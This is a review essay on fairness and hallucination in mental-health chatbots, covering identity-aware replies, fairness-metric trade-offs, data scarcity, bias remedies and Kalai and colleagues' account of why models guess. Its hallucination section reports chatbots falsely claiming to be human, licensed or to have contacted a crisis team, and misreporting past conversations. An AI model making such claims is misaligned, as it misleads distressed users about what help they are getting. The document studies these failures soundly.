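Suppose two men who take lithium for bipolar disorder ask a chatbot whether they can keep to their usual dose next month, and one adds that he will be fasting for Ramadan. He will go without water from dawn to sunset, and dehydration can raise lithium in the blood to a toxic level, so a competent reply tells him to talk to his prescriber before the fast begins. Sending both men the same reply without that warning would put the fasting man in danger, so his fast justifies giving him a different reply. If the chatbot knew only that he had a Muslim name, it could ask whether he planned to fast, but it should not assume so.

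Suppose two women tell a chatbot that they have slept badly since a break-up and want help calming down at night. One mentions that she is Black. The chatbot asks her whether she uses drugs and gives her the address of a clinic. It asks the other woman what she thinks about when she lies awake and teaches her a breathing exercise. Asking about drugs can be sensible when someone sleeps badly, but that reason applies equally to both women.

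Most fairness tests would penalise the chatbot in both cases. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated ignoring group differences as the ideal. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions of their own, half of which call for a distinction between groups. One asks which headgear a shop with a no-headwear rule may refuse to allow a job applicant, a baseball cap or a hijab. (US law protects the hijab.)

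Each model gets two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions requiring a distinction between groups for which the model draws the right one. Contextual awareness falls when the model draws needless distinctions. It is the number of correct distinctions divided by the sum of that number and the number of distinctions drawn where the model should have treated the groups alike. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures, where guessing scores about 0.33. Across ten models from 2024, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. The questions do not cover medical reasons for treating groups differently, so testing therapy chatbots would require a separate set.

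Someone would also have to decide when a chatbot's replies should vary with a client's identity. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the replies should match, should differ or could do either. The third label would be useful in therapy, where one good clinician might suggest a faith group to a religious client and another might not. The researchers, most of them at Meta, concede that such labels rest on contestable values.

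### Fairness measures that conflict

Even if people agreed on the correct answers, they would still have to choose between measures of fairness, which can conflict. The conflict is easiest to see in a classifier that flags users who may be suicidal, but researchers first analyzed it in criminal courts, where a program called COMPAS scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have received a high-risk score. The company that makes COMPAS replied that a high score meant the same for both groups, since a similar share of high scorers in each went on to reoffend.

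Both claims were true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they had to be, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended and 39% of the White ones did. Her argument rests on one equation:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

For a suicide-risk detector, p is the share of a group that is at risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are at risk. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of people at risk whom the detector misses, so its sensitivity is 1−FNR. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people not at risk whom it flags.

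In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 10,000 users, with 1% at risk in group A and 4% in group B. In both groups, the detector misses one in ten people at risk (FNR = 0.1), and half of its flags are correct (PPV = 0.5).

| | Group A (p = 1%) | Group B (p = 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 100 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 360 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 360 |
| People not at risk | 9,900 | 9,600 |
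| False-alarm rate | 0.9% | 3.8% |

In both groups, half of the detector's flags are correct (a PPV of 0.5), and the detector finds the same share of people at risk. Yet a person who is not at risk is about four times as likely to be flagged in group B as in group A. The developer could lower group B's false-alarm rate to 0.9% and keep the sensitivity, but then about 80% of the flags in group B would be correct, against 50% in group A. With the lower false-alarm rate and a PPV of 0.5, the detector would have to miss 78% of the people at risk in group B.

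The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same rate of risk or the detector is never wrong when it flags someone. A better detector makes the conflict matter less. With a PPV of 0.9, the false-alarm rates would be about 0.1% and 0.4%. The second is still four times the first, but both are low.

Which measure developers should relax depends on what happens after a flag. Chouldechova notes that a high-risk score can bring a person help as well as punishment. If a flag only displays a helpline number, a false alarm does little harm and equal sensitivity seems the fairer aim. If it sends police to someone's home, the difference between 0.9% and 3.8% is hard to defend. Developers also have to estimate p, and they will underestimate it in any group whose members tend to hide suicidal thoughts.

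### Small gaps need large samples

Suppose a chatbot replies appropriately to 90% of messages from one group and 87% from another. Over a million messages from the second group, that gap would mean 30,000 additional bad replies. Researchers would need about 1,770 rated replies per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A developer who wanted this precision for every combination of five groups, four diagnoses and three languages would need about 106,000 replies across the 60 combinations. A clinician spending two minutes on each reply would need about 3,500 hours to rate them all, and having a second clinician rate every reply would double the total hours.

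With 60 comparisons, about three would look significant by chance even if the chatbot had no bias. The simplest correction divides the significance level by 60, which raises the required sample to about 3,950 replies per group.

Published studies fall far short of this. Gabriel and colleagues calculated that one of their experiments needed at least 64 samples to detect a moderate difference. In their comparison of replies to real posts, GPT-4 guessed the writers' race, and the Asian and White groups were both smaller than that. Samples this small can reveal a large gap but will usually miss a small one, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that none exists.

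Researchers need far fewer test cases if they send each case twice and change only the group. If the chatbot makes an error only for the second group in 4% of pairs and only for the first in 1%, about 430 pairs are enough to detect the three-point gap. This advantage shrinks if the chatbot's replies vary a lot from run to run, because many pairs will then differ for reasons unrelated to the group.

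A study can also collect many replies but cover few cases. Asking a model about the same ten patients 177 times each produces 1,770 replies but reveals little about how it would respond to an eleventh. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (2025) describes software that addresses part of this problem by generating hundreds of simulated mental health patients who vary in demographic group and writing style. Its usefulness depends on how closely these simulated patients resemble real ones.

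### Why real transcripts are scarce and what can replace them

Few researchers have access to real therapy sessions, and the collections they do have contain few people. *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks* (2025) used 77 sessions with six clients and two therapists. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) had 318 sessions with 45 clients, and its two expert supervisors rated 30 of them. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) had many more sessions, 1,610, but only 37 clients. If one in ten of those clients belonged to a minority, the collection would include about four minority clients, however many sessions each attended.

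All these clients had also reached a therapist. Many people never do, and they are the most likely to have a chatbot as their only help. A model trained on clinic transcripts would learn least about them.

Privacy concerns explain much of the scarcity of training data. Researchers can replace names and places with placeholders, but a client's story may still identify her. Chung and colleagues warn that a model fine-tuned on patient records may reveal parts of those records in its replies. They argue that patients should give explicit consent after learning how a developer will use their data.

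Many developers avoid the problem by having an LLM write the transcripts. For the counselling system *PSY-STEP* (2026), researchers generated all of the dialogues from anonymous problem descriptions supplied by crowd workers, so no client's records were at risk. Synthetic transcripts are also cheap, and researchers can publish them. In tests, researchers can change one detail of a case and hold the rest constant, which no archive of real sessions allows.

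Synthetic conversations are a poorer guide to how therapy goes. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) compared 200 real sessions of exposure therapy for trauma with 200 written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The speakers took turns in almost the same way, but the average real utterance was three times as long, partly because real clients sometimes talk at length. The synthetic therapists often failed to monitor distress properly, although the protocol calls for a rating about every five minutes. One interrupted a client's account of the trauma to praise her insight, which sounds kind but breaks off the exposure.

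*Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that emotional intensity fluctuated much more in 76 real CBT sessions than in synthetic ones. The real sessions came from public video sites, and the clients were disproportionately women with a positive attitude to therapy. People who let strangers watch their therapy are also unusual, so these sessions would be a poor standard for judging how well a chatbot serves men who distrust therapy.

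Human writers can produce a closer substitute for real conversations. Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) published 86 German email counselling conversations in *GEMCo*. Two experienced counsellors wrote 50 of them, and the other 36 are exchanges between practising counsellors and trained students who played clients. The team compared these with 124 real conversations that clients had donated, which it could not release. The published and real conversations were almost as similar in their mix of counselling strategies as two random halves of the real set were to each other.

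The clients differed more. Real clients wrote longer messages and began with sadness, where the students overplayed surprise. Nearly a quarter of the real exchanges ended after two messages or fewer, while every published conversation ran to completion. This gap is serious for research on bias, because people who stop writing after one reply may be the ones the reply served badly.

LLMs do even worse at representing a whole population. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) analysed 28,800 responses from four models that simulated people with different demographic profiles, and the results did not match the epidemiology of any real population. Demographic details accounted for 70.3 percentage points of the variation between the groups' average results, while the choice of model accounted for 1.5. Using simulated patients to test a chatbot for bias could be circular, since they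 may carry the same stereotypes as the chatbot. Synthetic data can show that a chatbot changes its reply when a client's race changes, but researchers need real people to learn how clients of that race describe despair or whether they come back after the first conversation.

### What the available remedies achieve

Balancing the training data is the most direct remedy. *Underneath the Numbers* (2024) cites work by Bailey and Plumbley, who redistributed training data to reduce gender bias in a simpler system, a program that detects depression. Such a program learns from a few thousand labelled examples, but a chatbot's pretraining text is much larger and mostly carries no record of who wrote it. Developers can therefore realistically balance only the smaller datasets they use for fine-tuning.

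Experiments by Demir and colleagues suggest that later training can undo the benefit. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 10,000 prompts in which no conversation mentioned a person. The resulting model treated the two versions of each prompt almost identically, but it was not very helpful. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward model, the program that stands in for human raters in RLHF. Its replies became more helpful, but the differences between groups also grew.

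The reward model was part of the cause, because it gave the same reply a higher score when the prompt mentioned a White person or a man. McCalla and colleagues had suggested that human feedback might add to bias in psychiatric diagnosis. This experiment supports the idea for general requests, though it tested only one small model, two races and two genders.

Demir and colleagues tried four ways of training against the effect. The most successful method rewrites both replies as if they were for the same person, scores them under the same prompt and penalises any gap between the average scores. It kept most of the gain in helpfulness and got the best marks from three LLM judges. All four methods slowed the growth of bias without stopping it. One made the model add paragraphs of unwanted commentary on the user's race or gender. Another did well on yes-or-no questions about topics such as loans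 but much worse on free text, so a good score on a multiple-choice test does not guarantee unbiased replies in a therapy conversation. When the researchers applied the penalty only to pairs whose replies should match, the replies that should differ kept their quality.

Ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow medical task can also make a model's ratings more stable when patient demographics change. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B gave the same urgency rating in about 96% of cases after the researchers inserted demographic or social details. MedGemma-27B, a larger medical model without that fine-tuning, changed its rating far more often. But stability alone is a weak standard, because a model that rated every patient as equally urgent would score 100%.

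If reward models learn biased preferences, a developer could recruit different raters, including people from the groups that use the chatbot and clinicians from several cultures and schools of therapy. This is a reasonable idea, but no published study seems to have measured its effect on therapy chatbots. A more varied panel might not solve the problem, because raters can hold stereotypes about their own group, and averaging their choices may give too little weight to the minority whose judgement the developer wanted.

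Prompting costs almost nothing, so companies are likely to try it first. In the study of difference awareness, Wang and colleagues gave three large models four instructions to avoid bias. Nearly every instruction made the models worse at recognising legitimate differences. Models that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation began to deny it. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led the models to make more needless ones. A chatbot told to avoid bias might leave out the lithium warning because the warning involves religion.

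The benefits may also disappear outside the laboratory. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied hiring decisions by models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. Simple anti-bias prompts had worked in earlier, artificial tests. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups despite the prompts. Therapy conversations contain far more personal detail than job applications, so such prompts may fail there too.

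In therapy, Gabriel and colleagues tested two instructions meant to reduce bias. When they told GPT-4 not to use race, gender or age, its replies to posts it attributed to Black writers remained less empathetic. When they told it to take these attributes into account, the differences between groups were not significant. Results for GPT-3.5 and Mental-LLaMA, a model trained on mental health data, were mixed. The GPT-4 result is encouraging, but some groups had too few posts to show that the gap had closed.

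Some newer methods separate the judgement about whether group membership matters from the reply. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models make this judgement before answering. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, and the ten models included GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K2.6, both current in 2026. However, supplying the correct judgement did not always improve the final answer and sometimes made it worse.

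A related approach hides the demographic details. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models made fairer decisions after seeing their own answer to a version of the prompt without those details, although some models sometimes overrode that answer. This could help the two women with poor sleep. For the man on lithium, the blinded answer would lack the warning if the redaction removed the mention of his fast.

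Karvonen and Marks instead edited the model's internal activity. They located the patterns that correlate with race and gender and neutralised them while the model ran, which reduced bias in every scenario they tested. In therapy, the same edit might weaken a chatbot's replies to a man who wants to talk about racism at work, so anyone using it there should check for that first.

### A research programme

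The most valuable new data would be conversations donated by people missing from existing collections, including people on waiting lists or who have tried a chatbot and given up. Recruiters should set targets for the number of people in each group, since extra sessions with the same few clients add little. *GEMCo* offers a workable model of consent. Clients donated voluntarily and could withdraw their data, and the counselling service removed identifying details before the researchers saw anything.

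Donors can easily withdraw a conversation from an archive, but its influence is difficult to remove once a model has learned from it. Donors should therefore decide separately whether researchers may use their conversations for testing and for training. Researchers can run tests on a secure computer at the clinic, so that only totals leave the building. Steigerwald and colleagues needed only such totals from the real conversations to check their public substitute, so other services could repeat the method in other languages.

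*Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (2026) discusses two ways to protect patients' privacy during training. In federated learning, each clinic trains a copy of the model on its own records and shares only the changes to the model's internal numbers. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single patient's record has much influence on the result. The noise may obscure patterns in small groups most, because the model has fewer of their records to learn from, so researchers should measure its effect on each group.

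Tests for bias should start with a bank of paired cases. Clinicians and people from the groups concerned would label whether the replies to each pair should match, should differ or could do either, and would record their disagreements. Researchers would then run whole conversations for each pair several times, on a named version of the model, with the sample size fixed in advance. They should keep some cases secret so that developers cannot train on them. Reports on crisis detectors should give the rate of risk, sensitivity, false-alarm rate and positive predictive value separately for each group, with a reason for favouring one measure over another.

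A team could use the same bank to find out where bias enters by testing one open model after pretraining, after fine-tuning and after RLHF. It could also train two copies of the model on preferences from different panels of raters and compare them, which would provide the missing evidence on rater selection. Demir and colleagues' work with a four-billion-parameter model suggests that a university could afford this, though larger models might behave differently.

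A reasonable sign of progress would be evidence that the share of appropriate replies differs by less than three percentage points between groups wherever replies should match. Failing to find a significant gap would not show this. If both groups truly receive 90% appropriate replies, ruling out a three-point gap takes about 1,700 replies per group, or fewer with paired cases. The chatbot must also keep the differences that clinicians consider justified, and no group's care may get worse, since a developer could close a gap by giving everyone poorer replies. An independent team should be able to repeat the result on unseen cases and on the next version of the model.

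Researchers could build the paired cases and run the training comparisons within a year or two, because neither requires patients. Collecting donated conversations from several countries will take longer. The slowest study would follow real users to see whether people in different groups keep using the chatbot and recover at similar rates. It should wait until the chatbot has passed the earlier tests.

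## Hallucination: false statements, missing warnings and why models produce them

A single reply can reveal a hallucination, whereas researchers have to compare a chatbot's replies to different people to find bias. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses "hallucination" only for confident answers that are false. The term should also cover unsupported statements, because a chatbot that correctly guesses a clinic's opening hours has still misled the user about how far to trust it.

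Many of these statements reach only the person who asked. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) describes a US survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, of whom 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Of these users, 91.7% found the advice somewhat or very helpful, and 63.3% had told nobody about it, so no parent or doctor could correct a false claim about medication.

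### What the false statements are about

Hallucinations about medicine and treatment are usually the easiest to refute. Suppose a woman has missed two weeks of lamotrigine, a mood stabiliser, and a chatbot tells her to resume her full dose. Any pharmacist could tell her that she should restart at a low dose, because suddenly taking the full one raises the risk of a dangerous rash. A chatbot can also misdescribe a therapy, for example by advising a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder to distract himself from his fear during exposure exercises.

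A chatbot may invent a clinic, give a wrong helpline number or promise free treatment that isn't free. It may also give a number that is out of date. The US National Eating Disorders Association closed its telephone helpline in 2023, but its number will appear many times in training data drawn from older web pages. Only a current directory can confirm these details. A person who has finally found the courage to call may not try a second number if the first is wrong.

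Chatbots can also make false statements about themselves, such as claiming to be human, to have alerted a crisis team or to be a licensed therapist. A licence means that someone has checked the therapist's training and that clients can complain to the body that issued it. A user who believes the chatbot has one may follow riskier advice or put off seeing a clinician. Two articles in the review by Diel and colleagues warn of a "therapeutic misconception", in which simulated empathy leads users to overestimate what a chatbot can do as a therapist. A false claim to be licensed would probably make this misconception worse.

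Pretraining may make models likely to claim credentials they don't have. When a client in a written dialogue asks whether the therapist is qualified, the therapist normally says yes and gives details. A model playing a therapist may do the same and invent a licence number. Sometimes a person supplies the false credential instead, as with the "Licensed CBT Therapist" on Character.ai. If a persona's instructions include claiming a licence, whoever wrote them and the company that allowed them are at fault.

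A chatbot may also misreport earlier conversations, for instance by telling a man that he promised to call his brother when he has never mentioned a brother. He could check the transcript, if he can find it, but someone who is exhausted or has a poor memory may trust the chatbot's account over their own. Features that summarise past conversations, such as OpenAI's safety notes, create more opportunities for this error.

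### Claims about a person's inner life

Statements about the user's feelings and motives are the hardest to check. Suppose a woman writes that she snapped at her mother on the phone and has felt awful since. The chatbot replies that she is angry because her mother never protected her as a child. No record shows why she snapped, and she may not know herself. Her agreement would prove little, because people readily accept a plausible explanation of their own behaviour.

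Therapists also offer interpretations. After weeks of hearing about this woman's childhood, a therapist might ask whether some of her anger began before the phone call. He bases the idea on what she has told him, offers it as a possibility and drops it if she says it doesn't fit. The chatbot invented an explanation from one message and stated it as fact. An evaluator who doesn't know the real reason for her anger can still tell the two apart by checking what in the conversation supports the interpretation and whether the wording leaves her free to reject it.

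Tentative wording does not by itself make a claim safe. If a chatbot says "Perhaps your father abused you" when nothing in the conversation points to abuse, the user could start to suspect something terrible without reason. This also differs from a claim about motives because the abuse either happened or did not, even if nobody can now find out.

### Lies and omissions

Unlike a person who lies, a model can hallucinate without any aim to deceive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a hallucinating model to a student who bluffs in an exam. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term confabulation for answers like these, which a model produces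 without enough knowledge and which change when someone repeats the question. A falsehood that the model learned from many web pages would be more likely to stay the same. People can still introduce deliberate deception, for example when a company instructs its chatbot to tell users that it is human.

An omission occurs when a reply leaves out information or safety guidance that a competent reply would have included. Suppose a man writes that he can't sleep, has given his dog away and wants to know how to fall asleep faster. The chatbot gives him sound advice about caffeine and screens. Everything it says is true, but it never asks about the dog, and giving away a loved pet can be a sign that someone is preparing for suicide.

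The man is unlikely to notice what is missing, and a program that checks each sentence against a medical reference would approve the whole reply. To find omissions, raters need to decide in advance what a good reply contains, and clinicians may disagree about that. Having a chatbot say less to avoid false statements can also make omissions more likely.

### Why pretraining leads to false statements

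Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, offer a mathematical explanation of hallucination. They show that a pretrained model will produce false statements even if its training text contains none. They later published a peer-reviewed version of this work with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

The reason is that a model can avoid false statements only if its probabilities separate them from valid ones. Kalai and colleagues test this by mixing valid statements with an equal number of random but plausible errors. They accept a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of statements that this test sorts wrongly is err_iiv, short for "is it valid". The share of errors in what the model itself generates, err, then has a lower limit:

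err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that consist of statements above the threshold. Pretraining keeps δ small, because if it were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities could improve its predictions.

Suppose a model has to name the birthday of a person whose birthday appears nowhere in its training text. Of the 365 possible dates, one is valid and 364 are errors. With no information about the date, the model gives each one a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The test therefore rejects every date, which is correct for all the errors but wrong for the valid date, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost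 the same as the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern. After pretraining, a model should hallucinate on at least roughly the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The rule builds on Alan Turing's method of using the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how many remain unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text repeats capitals constantly.

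By the same reasoning, a chatbot should be fairly reliable about the usual starting dose of sertraline, which thousands of pages repeat, but much less reliable about whether a particular county's crisis clinic opens on Sundays, which may appear on only one page.

### Why later training does not remove them

A pretrained model has to spread its probability over possible responses, but developers can later train it to abstain, or decline to answer, when it is not sure enough. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions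 of a model will tend to keep the version that guesses.

They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t), where t is the confidence that the tester wants before the model answers. For a model with confidence c, the expected score of answering is:

c − (1−c) × t/(1−t)

This is above zero only when c is greater than t, so a model scores best by answering only in that case. The table shows the results for a model that is 80% confident.

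| Required confidence t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

In the last row, if the model answers, it gains 0.8 points on average from being right and loses 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points on average from being wrong. Abstaining would earn 0, so the model should abstain. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2.) A tester might set t at 0.5 for recommending a self-help book and at 0.9 or higher for recommending a drug dose.

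Evidence that ordinary scoring rewards guessing comes from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple safeguard on four larger models. Each model answered twice, compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed. The table's wrong-answer rates are calculated from the published scores, and the remaining questions are abstentions.

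| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard reduced false answers in all four models, by about two thirds in three of them. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy alone would have rejected it.

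The researchers also told the models the penalty for a wrong answer. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by replying "I don't know" to every question. Stating the penalty therefore did not make these models cautious enough, although they abstained more as it rose. Newer models have since replaced all four.

### Objections to this explanation

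Some researchers think no change in scoring can eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that every LLM must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered from a fixed database, used a calculator for sums and said "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be of little use. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, their co-author Santosh Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce the rate to zero. The two groups disagree partly because they define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer, which would seem to include "I don't know".

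Models differ widely in how readily they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which researchers asked 57 models about invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". The models made up an answer 33.6% of the time. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. Recognising a made-up name is easier than recognising a gap in knowledge about a real drug, but the range suggests that much of the problem depends on how developers build a model.

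Models can also hallucinate when they know the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions, models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when the researchers asked about the relevant facts separately.

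Hu and colleagues think that a familiar association can outweigh the detail that matters. Many models, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, recommend walking because short distances are associated with walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. In a set of 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for the Gemini model to 36.4% for the DeepSeek model. A therapy chatbot might likewise answer correctly that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels, but then suggest ibuprofen to a man who says he takes lithium and, three sentences later, mentions a headache.

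This finding complicates the theory more than it contradicts it. Kalai and colleagues already list poor models as a cause of error, alongside missing facts. Hu and colleagues forced a choice between two answers, so their models could not abstain. Some people would also call the car-wash reply a reasoning mistake rather than a hallucination. Their mathematical account assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two answers, but real prompts often do. Still, a rule based on how often facts appear in the training text can't predict errors on facts that the model has evidently learned.

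Kalai and colleagues concede that the rule about facts seen once predicts few errors about academic publications, because web pages, CVs and reference lists mention most of them several times, yet models are notorious for inventing references. This is consistent with the rule, which sets only a minimum error rate, but the actual rate can be far higher. Repetition doesn't protect against outdated facts either, as with the closed eating disorder helpline.

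The theory also depends on what counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala counted as fact any statement that the source of the training text could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate only if it produced statements absent from Wikipedia. The newer theory allows any division of statements into valid ones and errors, but still assumes that the training text is free of errors. Text about mental health contains many errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect false training text to raise error rates further.

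The claim about tests has weaker support than the mathematics. The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scores would favour a model that guesses, but it doesn't show how much those scores have influenced the models that companies release. GPT-5-mini is evidence that a company will sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy for fewer errors. Human feedback may also contribute to hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale* lists it as a separate source because raters prefer replies that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument about incentives to the reward models used in training and to LLM judges. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results in which GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning.

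The scoring rule has further limits when applied to therapy, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It penalizes a wrong date and a wrong dose equally unless the tester sets different penalties. It is designed for single factual questions, but a reply to a distressed person may contain ten claims and several suggestions. Someone must also decide which answers are correct, which is often impossible for claims about a user's inner life.

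The rule's most serious flaw is that it treats abstention as neutral. If a man asks how many of his tablets would be dangerous, "I don't know" earns 0 and counts as a safe result. But he needs the chatbot to ask whether he is thinking of killing himself and to help him reach someone. A chatbot trained only to avoid false statements could learn to fail him without lowering its score.

### How often one model failed

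Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, measured false statements and omissions separately. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 2,075 constructed messages. Each message combined a topic, a situation, up to three details about the user and up to two tones, such as hopeless or angry. They took some situations from the support forums Reddit and HealingWell and wrote others.

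GPT-4o turned each combination into a first-person message. It also filtered out implausible combinations, such as a retired teenager, before experts reviewed the rest. Three people then labelled each of Llama's replies, and senior experts settled their disagreements. The study does not report how often the three agreed. Agreement matters most for omissions, because raters have to judge what a reply should have contained.

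Llama hallucinated in 6.5% of replies (134) and omitted something important in 13.2% (273). The rates varied widely by topic:

| Topic | Messages | Hallucination | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 174 | 10.9% | 13.2% |
| Finding professional care | 155 | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| Anxiety | 300 | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| Depression | 348 | 7.5% | 18.7% |
| Social life and relationships | 179 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
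| Treatment approaches | 272 | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Crisis and suicidality | 163 | 4.3% | 36.2% |
| Other conditions alongside | 189 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Identity and self-perception | 184 | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| Administrative and legal matters | 98 | 0% | 6.1% |

Replies to crisis messages had a below-average hallucination rate but by far the highest omission rate. Counting only false statements would have placed Llama's crisis replies among its safest, although more than a third lacked something the raters considered necessary. Raters expected safety guidance in crisis replies even when the user had not asked for it, which may explain part of the high omission rate. That expectation is reasonable, since a person in danger may not ask for a helpline.

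Medication had the highest hallucination rate, but this is based on only 19 replies, so the true rate for messages like these could plausibly be from about 7% to 16%. Ni and colleagues also counted wrong clinical statements and invented medical resources together, so we cannot tell from their figures how often Llama made up a service or a phone number. Their definition of hallucination does not specifically cover false credentials or invented motives.

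To find out what made failures more likely, the researchers paired failed messages with successful ones that were similar in three of the four elements and compared the fourth. Only the situation made a consistent difference. Messages that led to hallucinations averaged 21.9 words, against 17.1 for their matches, and read at a higher school grade level (12.7 against 10.1). Messages that led to omissions averaged 21.6 words, against 12.9 for their matches, and had more subordinate clauses, medical terms and ambiguous pronouns.

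Ni and colleagues connect this to the long, complicated stories people tell when they seek help, but their "longer" messages averaged only 22 words, about one sentence. The study therefore supports a link with length and complexity only within short messages. A four-paragraph message may be harder for a model to handle than the study's averages suggest.

A further comparison suggests that short messages can also lead to failures. GPT-4o compared messages that led to failures with very similar ones that did not, and rated ambiguity as the most severe difference for both hallucinations and omissions. One failure followed the question "How long does depression last?", which does not say whether the person means one episode or a lifetime. Fewer than half of the hallucinations and a quarter of the omissions had a close enough match for this analysis, so it is more useful as a source of ideas than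 as a measurement.

The evidence on tone is also mixed. Hopeless, anxious and confused tones were among the strongest predictors of omission in a statistical model, but tone made no significant difference when the researchers compared matched messages. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists tone alongside context as a consistent influence.

The matched comparison found no significant effect of the user's background, but it was too weak to show that Llama served everyone equally well. Each identity appeared in only about 2% of messages; women, for example, appeared in 1.9%, or about 39 messages. Among the 76 matched hallucinations, one or two would be expected to mention any given identity, so even a doubled risk would be easy to miss. The same method also found no significant effect of topic, although omission rates ranged from 3.7% to 36.2% across topics. The result therefore does little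 to weaken the evidence that a patient's identity can change what a model recommends.

### Whether newer models do better

Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024, and Ni and colleagues call for others to repeat the study on different models. Research on hallucination in health care as a whole is limited. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* included 21 sources, only five of which were empirical, and their definitions and methods varied too much for the reviewers to combine the results.

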